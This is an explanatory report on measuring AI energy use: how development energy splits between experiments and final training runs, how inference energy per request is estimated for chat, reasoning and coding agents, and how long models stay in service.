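A company that rents a chip pays the same hourly rate whether the chip is working or idle. Chips are idle for more of the time during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail, engineers debug them, and there are gaps between jobs. An idle chip draws less power, so experiments should account for a smaller share of the energy than of the spending.

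Dividing Olmo 3's chip energy by its chip-hours gives an average of about 630 W per chip in the final runs and 580 W in the experiments, a gap of only 8%. If the gap were the same at OpenAI, and every chip-hour cost the same, final runs would have taken 10.3% of the energy instead of 9.6%. Paid hours with no job running could widen the gap. But even if OpenAI's chips had drawn half as much power in experiments as in final runs, the final runs would have taken only 17.5% of the energy.

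Counting calculations instead of energy makes a bigger difference, because an idle chip still draws some power but does no calculations. Low utilisation in experiments therefore raises the final runs' share of the FLOP. Morrison's paper mistakenly says the opposite, that measuring in FLOP would make the gap between experiments and final runs even larger.

Chip prices also make it harder to estimate energy from spending. Newer chips cost more per hour and do more work per watt-hour, and the companies may not use the same mix of chips for experiments as for final runs. An H100 uses roughly 1.3 kWh per hour, including the allowances Epoch AI used for Grok 4. At $2 an hour, OpenAI's $5 billion would buy 2.5 billion H100-hours, or 3.2 TWh. At $1.50 an hour the total would be 4.3 TWh, and at $3 it would be 2.1 TWh. These figures give only an order of magnitude, because many of the chips OpenAI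 rented in 2024 may have been older.

Applying a company's share to a single model is the more serious mistake. OpenAI's 9.6% covers GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the video model Sora Turbo, the o-series of reasoning models and various updates, so we can't infer that developing any one of them took ten times the resources of its final run. Multiplying Grok 4's 310 GWh by ten would be worse still, because it would apply a ratio from OpenAI's whole range to a single xAI model.

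Experiments can also benefit later models. Lakim and colleagues note that their team processed web text in every language, not only Arabic, so the energy used could be split with later projects. Much of what a large developer learns from a year of experiments must also carry over to later models, and there is no obvious method for dividing the energy those experiments used between models.

### Inference inside training

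Generating attempts for reinforcement learning and writing synthetic data are both inference. Morrison calls the first "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". For Olmo 3, generating attempts used 0.1 GWh in the final runs. The experiments took another 830,000 chip-hours, or about 1.0 GWh at 600 W per chip with the paper's overheads. Adding the 2.0 GWh for synthetic data brings the total for inference to about 3.2 GWh, roughly a quarter of the energy used to make Olmo 3.

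An engineer who classifies work by what the chips are doing would call that quarter inference. For comparing training with use, that would be wrong, because the energy was spent before any of the public's requests and does not grow with them. A better rule is to ask who the output was for:

- If a developer runs a model in order to make or test another model, the energy counts as training or development.
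- If a developer runs a model to answer a user, the energy counts as inference.

Under this rule, the energy used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning counts toward the final run if the attempts help train the released model, and toward experiments otherwise. The energy used to generate synthetic data counts toward development but not toward the final run. Epoch AI and Morrison both make this distinction, so their figures are easier to compare.

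The rule also covers a released model that generates training data for its successor. The energy used to generate that data counts toward the successor's development, even if the old model runs on the same servers that handle public requests. If a developer later trains on users' conversations, the energy used to generate the answers in them still counts as inference, because the model generated those answers for the users.

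The same energy can count as inference for one company and as part of training for another. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Anthropic's servers answered those requests as they would a customer's, so they count as inference in Anthropic's accounts. MiniMax used the exchanges as training data, but the energy used to generate them isn't part of its own electricity use. An industry total should count that energy once. The amount is small, since 13 million exchanges use 130 MWh even at a generous 10 Wh each.

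Employees' use of a model is harder to classify. Engineers may use a model to write code for the next one, which is development, but they also use it for ordinary office work. Developers would have to separate the two uses in their own records, and an outsider can only note how a published figure counts them.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a model shortly before its planned release. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had been due in October and that researchers had raised safety concerns during testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

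The shelved model used energy in training but served no public requests, so it never reaches a crossover point. A comparison limited to released models omits this training energy, although all of it is part of OpenAI's electricity use for the year.

How much of that energy was wasted depends on what OpenAI reused. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Many of the largest training runs last over 100 days, so OpenAI probably did not train GPT-6.2 Astra from scratch in that time. It could have corrected the shelved model with further training, or repeated only the post-training, starting from the base model of GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched in September. It may also have already had a separate run under way.

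OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as a new model, not a modification of an earlier one, and applies its training data disclosures to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". This is consistent with a series of models built on one base, but the statement concerns data and does not establish what GPT-6.2 Astra took from GPT-6.1.

If OpenAI produced GPT-6.2 by continuing to train the shelved GPT-6.1, the energy used for GPT-6.1 also contributed to GPT-6.2, and little of it was lost. If both came from the GPT-6 base, only the training specific to GPT-6.1, including its post-training, was lost. For Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model, the post-training not shared with Instruct was 6% of the whole run, though OpenAI's proportion could be much higher. The most energy would have been lost if GPT-6.1 was trained completely separately,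 though its test results and training data could still have been useful. In every case, the energy should be counted once in OpenAI's development total, and not again under GPT-6.2.

### Which total to use

The energy used in the final training run is the right figure for a question about one model, such as whether its inference has used more energy than its training. That energy clearly belongs to the model, while the experiments also contributed to other models. It is also usually the only figure an outsider can estimate.

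All development energy is the right figure for measuring how much energy a developer or the industry uses to keep producing models. The inference figure must then cover every model that the development supported. Comparing Olmo 3's 12.3 GWh with the energy used by requests to the 32B Think model alone would attribute the whole family's development energy to that one model.

Whether training includes all R&D or only the final runs can change which is larger, training or inference. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to Epoch AI, not including what Microsoft presumably spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Inference was 26% of OpenAI's computing costs if all R&D counts as training, and 79% if only the final runs are counted.

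Short service lives make the choice more important. A developer that replaces its models twice as often may need more experiments, or it may reuse most of the old ones, and a comparison based on final runs doesn't show which. Multiplying the energy of all a developer's final runs by 4 to 10 gives a rough development total for its whole range of models. The multiplier is based on the three companies' spending and on Olmo 3's ratio of 6.3.

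## Estimating the energy of answering requests

A small error in the estimated energy per request becomes a large error in the total. At a billion requests a day, an error of 0.1 Wh per request adds up to 36.5 GWh in a year, about as much as the final training run of GPT-4. Published estimates differ by far more than 0.1 Wh. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 estimates, includes 33 for a short chat answer, which range from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh even after Bahi adjusts them to cover the same equipment.

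### From the input to the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads all the input tokens in parallel, which uses the chips heavily for a short time. In the second, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. *AgentStop* (2026) shows both stages in a power trace of a coding model running on an Apple laptop, with sharp spikes while the model reads and a lower, longer draw while it writes. In ordinary chat, writing usually takes most of the energy because it lasts much longer.

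The model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to process that text again for every new token. Looking up these cached results takes less energy than processing new text. Lookups add very little to the energy used by a short chat but a lot to the energy used by coding agents.

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Fetching them for one user is wasteful, so providers group requests into batches, and the chip generates the next token of every answer in the batch together. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) calculates that, for GPT-4o, going from four requests at a time to eight cuts the energy per request by about 45%, and going from eight to sixteen cuts it by another 43%. Larger batches may make each user wait slightly longer.

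*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) compares published results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Adjusted to the same number format, the results are about 1 Wh per request in a benchmark that ran one request at a time, and 0.04 and 0.05 Wh in two that imitated a busy service. An estimate based on running one request at a time can therefore be 20 times too high for a popular chatbot, although it may be about right for a model that hardly anyone uses.

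Providers also keep spare servers running for busy hours and breakdowns. A full estimate must include the electricity these idle servers use, divided among the requests that other servers answer.

### The formula, with one server's numbers

For a server that is answering requests steadily:

energy per request = server power × PUE ÷ requests completed per hour

If power is in watts, the result is in watt-hours. Oviedo and colleagues, all at Microsoft, use an equivalent formula based on tokens per second. Their inputs for DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, serve as an example. The server has ten H100 chips and a rated power of 12.5 kW, and it draws 70% of that on average. In published benchmarks, it generates 1,300 output tokens per second across all concurrent requests. The PUE is 1.2, near the middle of the study's range.

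| Step | 300-token answer | 5,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Server power (12.5 kW × 0.7) | 8.75 kW | 8.75 kW |
| With PUE of 1.2 | 10.5 kW | 10.5 kW |
| Output tokens per hour | 4.68 million | 4.68 million |
| Requests per hour | 15,600 | 936 |
| Energy per request | 0.67 Wh | 11.2 Wh |

The study's own medians for this model, 0.63 and 10.6 Wh, come from a simulation that draws 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE.

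The number of requests per hour is the hardest input to know. Two benchmarks of another open model, Llama 3.1 405B, used servers with eight H100 chips and the same input and output lengths, yet one reached 2,050 tokens per second and the other 3,662. With the same power and PUE, this difference changes the energy per request by a factor of 1.8.

Long inputs also slow the server down. When each request to DeepSeek-R1 has 5,000 input tokens instead of 500, the benchmarked output falls from 1,300 to 378 tokens per second, and a 500-token answer takes 3.9 Wh instead of 1.1 Wh. Epoch AI estimates that a request to GPT-4o with about 100,000 input tokens uses 40 Wh, though caching can avoid much of this energy use when the model has already processed the text.

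To represent a typical leading chatbot, Oviedo and colleagues pool their results for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters. For answers with a median length of 300 tokens, the median energy per request is 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of requests use 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. For long answers, with a median of 5,000 tokens, the median energy is 3.91 Wh, and the middle half use 2.15 to 7.05 Wh. The abstract of the 2026 version in *Joule* gives the same median and range for the shorter answers. For long requests, it gives only an increase of "more than an order of magnitude", which is consistent with 3.91 Wh.

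The figure for long answers is probably somewhat low because the simulation holds a server's speed constant beyond the answer lengths tested in the benchmarks, while real servers slow down as answers grow. Both medians assume busy servers and exclude the energy used by spare capacity and by the network switches that connect servers. The study adds these only when it calculates totals.

### What Google measured

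The best evidence on a real service comes from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They recorded the power of the machines that ran Google's Gemini assistant and its small supporting models, which classify and route requests. They then divided each model's energy use over a day or longer by the number of requests it handled in that time. By this method, the median text request in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh.

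| Part of the 0.24 Wh | Energy |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 Wh |
| Processors and memory in the same servers | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.02 Wh |

The measurement leaves out training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's device. This makes it suitable for comparing with training energy, unlike Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh, which includes a share of the energy used in development.

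Energy estimates depend heavily on what a study counts. Google's engineers got 0.10 Wh for the same service, rather than 0.24 Wh, when they counted only the AI chips in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per request. Few published figures are as complete as the 0.24 Wh figure. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that give an energy value, only one fully counts idle machines.

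Google's figure of 0.24 Wh is also an unusual kind of median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per request for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that served the middle request, rather than measuring each request separately and taking the median. Some requests to that model would have used much more.

Other estimates for ordinary chat are close to Google's. Bahi finds five estimates, including Google's, for the default models of ChatGPT or Gemini or for a generic large service, all between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Only Google's comes with a published measurement. OpenAI has not published a method for its 0.34 Wh, and outsiders calculated the other three. Epoch AI calls its own 0.3 Wh "relatively pessimistic", meaning that many requests may use less.

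### The 33-fold fall in a year

Elsworth and colleagues also report that the median Gemini request used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier, which together make a factor of about 32. The model improvements include designs that use only part of the model for each token, arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits, and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones.

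Google's figures imply that the median request used about 8 Wh in May 2024. That is more than twice the 3 Wh that was then a common estimate for ChatGPT, and critics were already calling that estimate too high when Google published. Some of the fall may therefore reflect an inefficient starting point. The median would also fall if Google moved ordinary requests from a large model to a small one, even if neither model had become more efficient.

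The 33-fold fall describes a service whose models changed during the year, so it is mostly the wrong adjustment for a single model with a short life. A model in service for eight months gains from better software, fuller servers and newer chips, but not from a smaller successor. The provider can still make the model itself smaller by compressing it after release, if this doesn't make its answers worse.

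Oviedo and colleagues estimate these gains separately. Better hardware and data centres alone would lower the median from 0.31 Wh to 0.16 Wh, better serving software alone to 0.11 Wh, and better models alone to 0.08 Wh. They expect a combined 8- to 20-fold reduction from changes already in use or close to it. Since much of that depends on new models, a calculation for one model should use a smaller reduction or, preferably, a separate energy figure for every few months of its life.

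### Why some estimates are ten or fifty times higher

Jegham and colleagues estimate the energy per request for 30 models, and some of their estimates are far higher than Google's. GPT-4o needs 0.42 Wh for a short request, in line with the other estimates. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 needs 7.0 Wh for the same request, 21.4 Wh for one with 1,000 tokens each of input and output, and 39.2 Wh for one with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. The University of Rhode Island's estimate for GPT-5, reported by Tom's Hardware, is up to 40 Wh for a medium-length response.

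Both the method and the length of the output contribute to the gap. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 makes it possible to roughly separate the two effects, because the models have the same underlying design but R1 reasons at length before answering.

| Estimate for a 300-token answer | Energy |
|---|---|
| Oviedo and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 Wh |
| Jegham and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | 3.5 Wh |
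| Jegham and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 Wh |

The 3.5 Wh estimate is 5.6 times the 0.63 Wh estimate, and most of the difference must come from method, since the design and the length are about the same. Jegham and colleagues infer the hardware from how fast the public service responds to a user, and assume that each server handles eight requests at a time. Oviedo and colleagues start from benchmarks of a full server, which can handle many more. If every doubling of the batch size kept saving 43%, a batch of 64 would reduce the 3.5 Wh to 0.65 Wh. This is only an illustration, since the savings probably shrink at larger sizes, but the assumed batch size could account for nearly the whole difference.

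The difference between 3.5 and 23.8 Wh is a further factor of 6.8. Longer output probably explains most of it, because R1's reasoning tokens use energy like any others. Oviedo and colleagues' estimate is for 300 output tokens in total, so it describes an answer with very little reasoning.

Long reasoning uses a lot of energy. Oviedo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 11,287 tokens per request and used a median of 7.45 Wh on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which they convert to 20.9 Wh on H100s. More than 20 Wh is therefore realistic for a very long answer on older chips, but much too high for a short answer at a busy service.

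The energy that reasoning adds varies so much between models that no single multiplier can convert an energy figure for chat into one for reasoning. Fortune (2025) reports a test in which researchers gave several models the same questions on the same hardware. One of Microsoft's Phi 4 models used more than 500 times as much energy with reasoning on as with it off. OpenAI's largest open model, gpt-oss, used 1.6 times as much on its "high" setting as on "low".

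Bahi's reference value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, with a range of 1.1 to 34 Wh. This is close to the 3.91 Wh for long answers, but nine of the ten estimates behind it come from Jegham and colleagues, so it depends on their assumptions about batching. An estimate of 4 or 5 Wh is reasonable when the answer's length is unknown. If the number of tokens is known, it is better to calculate the energy from that.

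### Why a total needs the mean

The total energy of answering many requests is their number multiplied by the mean energy per request. For AI requests, using the median instead usually gives too low a total, because a few long requests use far more energy than the rest and raise the mean above the median. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because they wanted a figure for a typical user that extreme cases would not distort, but a total has to include those cases.

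At the median of 0.31 Wh per request, a billion requests a day would use 0.31 GWh. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.73 GWh, partly because they multiply totals by 1.31 to account for networking (10%), demand that varies during the day (8%), and spare servers (10%). The rest of the difference comes from using the mean rather than the median.

| Calculation for a billion requests a day | Energy per day |
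|---|---|
| Median of 0.31 Wh | 0.31 GWh |
| The same, with networking and standby | 0.41 GWh |
| Mean, with networking and standby | 0.73 GWh |
| The same, if 10% of requests are long | 1.7 GWh |

Dividing 0.73 GWh by 1.31 billion requests gives a mean of 0.56 Wh per request, 1.8 times the median. Much of the gap between the mean and the median comes from answer length. The simulation has many short answers and a few very long ones, so the median length is 300 tokens but the mean is about 430. Differences between the three models widen the gap further.

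The last row shows how misleading the median can be. If a tenth of the requests are long, the total energy more than doubles, and the long requests account for about 60% of it. The median would rise only slightly, because the other nine-tenths of requests are unchanged. Oviedo and colleagues assumed this one-in-ten split because it puts about half of all tokens in long requests, as in public data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. They repeat in their *Joule* abstract that such a share can more than double the total.

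Google has not published a mean for Gemini. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of Gemini requests would probably understate the total, but it is unclear by how much. The ratio of 1.8 doesn't apply directly, because Google's figure already averages over all requests to one model and leaves out only the differences between models. The 1.31 doesn't apply either, because 0.24 Wh already includes idle machines.

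### Coding agents

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model work on a task by itself, reading files, running commands and checking the results. One user instruction can trigger dozens of model calls. Here, the instruction and everything it triggers count as one request, so the energy per request can be hundreds of times that of a chat answer.

Direct measurements exist for small open models. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a test in which an agent using the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.8 worked through 50 software problems, one after another. The whole server drew 1,406 W on average, of which the two AI chips used 56% and the ordinary processors 24%. In Google's measurement of a chat service, AI chips used about 70% of the energy of the active servers. Measuring only an agent's AI chips and scaling up to the whole server with a factor from chat may therefore underestimate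 the energy used.

The agent's power draw hardly changed during a task, but later steps tended to take longer and so used more energy. At 1,406 W, ten minutes of work uses 234 Wh, excluding cooling. A commercial service that shared its servers among many users would use less energy for the same work, although commercial models are often much larger.

More elaborate agents generally use more energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares four ways of setting up a model for software tasks. The simplest setup used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the most complex setup did not use the least in any of them.

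For the large commercial models that most programmers use, the available figures are estimates from users' own records. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a count of tokens for every model call. Two users have multiplied these counts by an assumed energy per token. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, derived the energy per token from Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a very long request to GPT-4o. Couch assumed that different kinds of token use energy in proportion to Anthropic's prices, which gave these values:

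| Kind of token | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Output | 1,950 |
| Fresh input | 390 |
| Input read from the cache | 39 |

These values are rough because prices depend on business strategy as well as cost, and because Couch deliberately chose the most pessimistic of Epoch AI's three cases. For comparison, 0.31 Wh for 300 output tokens is about 1,000 Wh per million tokens, roughly half of Couch's value for output.

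In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of work in the same way, using three sets of published energy values. Hausfather typed 1,138 instructions, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. The central estimate is 170 kWh (range 70 to 330 kWh), or about 150 Wh per instruction (range 60 to 290 Wh).

| | Couch | Hausfather |
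|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the median session | 0.59 million | about 10 million |
| Energy of the median session | 41 Wh | about 600 Wh |
| Energy of a working day | 1,300 Wh (median) | 3,000 Wh (average) |
| Energy per million tokens of all kinds | 69 Wh | 60 Wh |

One session used 15 times as much energy as the other, almost entirely because its user asked more of the agent. The estimates nearly agree per token, but their agreement is less convincing because both assume that reading a token from the cache takes a tenth of the energy of reading a fresh one. In Hausfather's records, 96% of the tokens came from the cache and 0.4% were output, so the total depends heavily on that assumption. Hausfather's range covers ratios from 1% to 25%, and no provider has published the actual figure.

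Bahi uses 150 Wh as the reference value for a task given to an agent, and warns that the agent figures are the least certain in the database. The reference value for a whole session, 321 Wh, is the midpoint between Couch's and Hausfather's averages and doesn't match either one. A white paper from the carbon accounting company Watershed, which Hausfather cites, gives 50 to 500 Wh for a workflow with 5 to 50 calls to a leading model. This range is better for long tasks in general than either person's average.

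Even a few agent tasks can account for most of the energy a model uses to answer requests. Bahi's example of a day's use has 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task. Together they use 176 Wh, 85% of it for the agent task. The mean is 6.5 Wh per request, 19 times the median of 0.34 Wh. If a model serves both chat and agents, a published figure for chat is therefore a poor basis for estimating its total energy.

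### Models that outsiders cannot measure

Researchers can run an open model on their own server with a power meter attached, but they can't do this with closed models such as Claude, Gemini or GPT. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates the energy use of closed models from measurements of open ones. The group measured open models on known hardware, in more than 2,400 test runs with over 425 million tokens. It matches each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, and uses their measured power to estimate a range of energy per token.

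The dashboard applies the estimates to standard chat and agent sessions, taken from public records of real use. Its totals include energy for the rest of the server, idle capacity and cooling. This is clearly better than using token prices to stand in for energy, because the power figures come from measurements. The match is still a guess, because two models can respond at the same speed while running on different chips or with different batch sizes, and an outsider could not tell.

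The dashboard assumes a PUE of 1.45, an American average, while Google reports 1.09 for its own data centres. Changing 1.45 to 1.1 lowers the energy estimate by about a quarter. The dashboard also gives every model the same number of tokens. This allows a fair comparison of energy per token, but it makes a model that writes three times as much as its rivals to do the same job look more efficient than it is.

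### Requests, tokens or completed tasks

The last problem also arises when engineers compress a model to save energy. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) tests agents whose parameters take up four bits each. The compressed models generally used less energy per token, but some needed many more tokens to finish the work, and the energy per completed task could be up to 3.5 times as high. Measuring only the energy per token would miss this increase.

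| Unit | Best used for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Comparing a model's total use with its training | An average for chat does not fit agents or long reasoning |
| Token | Comparing servers, or estimating requests of known length | Output, fresh input and cached input use very different amounts |
| Completed task | Choosing between models or settings for the same work | Results depend on the task and on what counts as finished |

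The request is usually the practical unit for the comparison with training, because companies publish numbers of requests or users more often than numbers of tokens. The energy figure and the count must then use the same definition of a request. If a company counts each of an agent's model calls as a separate request, multiplying that count by 150 Wh per instruction would overstate the energy by a factor of about 12, at Hausfather's rate of 12 calls per instruction.

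A provider's published token counts give a better estimate, as long as they separate output, fresh input and cached input. If each of Hausfather's 3.2 billion tokens used as much energy as one of Couch's output tokens, the total would be about 6,200 kWh, which is 37 times the central estimate of 170 kWh.

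## Measuring how long a model is used, and how heavily

Inference energy also depends on how long a model stays in service and how many requests it answers in that time. Developers publish the dates but rarely the requests. The dates are easy to misread too, because any of four events can pass for the end of a model:

- The developer releases a newer model.
- The developer makes the newer model the default in its own app, which moves everyone who never picks a model by hand.
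- The developer removes the old model from the app.
- The developer shuts the old model off for outside programmers, whose software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API).

For GPT-5, these events span more than a year.

| Event | Date | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a successor, GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5 stops being ChatGPT's default | Probably within weeks of that | Roughly 100 to 120 |
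| OpenAI removes GPT-5 from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | 190 |
| OpenAI shuts GPT-5 off for developers | 11 December 2026 | 491 |

The date of removal from ChatGPT comes from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the API shutdown date comes from OpenAI's schedule for developers. The two release dates come from the models' API names.

A model's service life lasts until its final shutdown, but for a chatbot's main model, the date it stops being the default usually matters most for energy, because most of its requests then go to another model. The API shutdown only limits how long the remaining requests can continue. If most of a model's requests come from developers, there may be no such sudden drop, and total energy use depends on how quickly they switch to a newer model.

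A model can remain available much longer through an API than in an app, or the reverse. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after 118 days but plans to keep it open to developers for 504 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers lost access to GPT-4.5 on 14 July 2025, 137 days after release, while ChatGPT's paying users could still turn it on in their settings until June 2026. It was therefore in service for about 16 months, although OpenAI described its use in ChatGPT as limited by the end.

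### Ten service lives

The next table gives the time each model was available to developers, based on the companies' own dates.

| Model | Available from | Withdrawn from developers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 February 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 4.5 |
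| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (due) | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (due) | 2.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Not before 9 November 2027 | At least 12 |

Some starting dates come from the model's API name, which includes the date the developer finalized that version. Release can follow a week or two later, which makes little difference for a model used for a year but would matter for one used for two months.

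Model lives are getting shorter much faster at Google than at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives each current model a date before which the company does not expect to retire it, apparently one year after release. Anthropic also tells users that it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, which also keeps lives long. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, 12 weeks before its introductory price was due to end.

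Anthropic also releases new models quickly. If its retirement dates fall a year after release, Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 came out on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026, so each of the first two was the newest Fable for less than three months. Anthropic still serves all three, and its table lists 16 active models, so a model there stays in service after a newer one comes out.

Google's releases in late 2026 show how short that time at the top can be. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) counted Neon as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Google's changelog, republished in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, dates the general release of Carbon to 10 November, Hydrogen to 12 November and Neon to 18 November. Argon had opened to all developers on 13 October, so the four general releases took 36 days.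 The seven-week count probably starts from an earlier, more limited release. Carbon followed Argon after 28 days, and Google will send all of Argon's requests to Carbon from 15 December.

When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Google often sends them to the successor instead, so a customer's software can keep requesting Gemini 3.7 Flash and get replies from 3.8 Flash. This makes usage records harder to interpret. The inference energy for those replies should be counted under the newer model, even if the customer's logs still show the old name.

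Published dates can also change or have exceptions. On 18 September 2026, Google said that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On 2 November it announced the end of 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and on 1 December it began sending their requests to newer models. Anthropic's dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the Claude service that Google manages, which have their own dates. Anthropic has also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying app users after its formal retirement, and to developers on request. These exceptions probably involve few requests, but they mean that a model can still be in use after its retirement date.

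### How fast requests move to a successor

No major developer publishes daily request counts for each of its models. The best substitute is data from the routing service OpenRouter. Fradkin (2025) found that use of a new model there rises quickly and stabilises within weeks. Some releases mainly drew requests away from existing models, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet displaced 3.5 Sonnet, while others mainly brought in new use. A successor's release therefore does not prove that its predecessor's traffic has started to fall.

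OpenRouter's customers are unusually free to switch models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, a 2026 study of the same market, argues that a model's traffic falls at least as fast in developers' own apps as on OpenRouter, because those apps usually change their default model on release day. It also argues that large companies with tested software switch more slowly. Both claims are reasonable, but OpenRouter's data can't confirm them because they include neither group.

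A model's share of traffic can also fall while its use holds steady or rises, so an energy estimate needs the number of requests rather than the share. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of the tokens that went to open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. A year later, no single model had more than a quarter of those tokens. But open-weight models' share of all traffic had grown to about a third, so DeepSeek's tokens fell by less than its share did, if they fell at all.

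Some software keeps calling an old model until the last day. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days in the matched changes. Developers tended to act earlier when they had longer notice. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of replacements were late, compared with 13% after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API. However, replacing the Assistants API required rewriting code, which may have encouraged planning.

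Kim's 82% is a share of code changes, not of requests. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classed only 40% as repairs to working products. Much of the rest may have been to software that hardly anyone was running. The study is good evidence that some requests continue until shutdown, but we can't tell from it whether they are 1% or 20% of the peak. OpenAI has described several of its retired models as having "declining usage", which suggests that the remaining share is often small.

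Scientific papers provide a longer record of model use. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) defines a model's lifespan as the unbroken period around its peak in which use stays at or above half the peak. Among 57 models whose use clearly rose and fell, lifespan was 23% shorter for each later year of release. At that rate, a model released three years later would have less than half the lifespan. The trend held when Trišović excluded models with short records, which makes it less likely that recent models look short-lived only because they have been tracked for less time.

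These lengths can't be used in an energy estimate. Models from 2023 appeared in the most papers about 18 months after release, by which time a company may have replaced its chatbot's default model several times. Papers take months to appear, and each counts once whether the research used ten requests to the model or ten million. Trišović's definition is still useful, because it measures how long heavy use lasts instead of when the last user leaves.

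### Equivalent days of full use

A model's whole history of use can be reduced to one number:

equivalent days of full use = total requests ÷ daily requests at peak

The peak should be an average over the busiest week, since a single record day would make the result too low.

Suppose a model receives one billion requests a day for 120 days. Its developer then releases a successor, and the old model's traffic declines with a half-life of 60 days, so it is 500 million a day on day 180 and 250 million on day 240. The developer withdraws the model on day 365, after 245 days of decline. The total is:

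total requests = daily peak × [full days + (half-life ÷ 0.693) × (1 − 2^(−days of decline ÷ half-life))]

= 1 billion × [120 + 86.56 × (1 − 0.059)]

= about 201 billion

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts a half-life into the total under a smoothly falling curve. A year in service is therefore equivalent to 201 days of full use. The lifespan would be 180 days by Trišović's definition, which is fairly close.

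The example assumes a 60-day half-life and full traffic from the first day. If traffic instead rose steadily over the first 30 days, the total would fall by 15 equivalent days. The next table shows the effect of changing other parts of the example.

| Change to the example | Equivalent days |
|---|---|
| None | 201 |
| Half-life of 14 days | 140 |
| Half-life of 120 days | 251 |
| Withdrawal on day 730 instead of day 365 | 206 |
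| Full use for 150 days instead of 120 | 229 |
| 80% of requests leave on day 120, and the rest decline with a half-life of 180 days | 152 |

Keeping the model available for another year adds only 5 equivalent days, while delaying its successor by a month adds 28. It therefore matters more to find out when heavy use ended than to find the exact retirement date. The last row is closer to a chatbot whose app switches all its users to the successor at once, while developers switch more slowly. For such a model, 201 may be too high.

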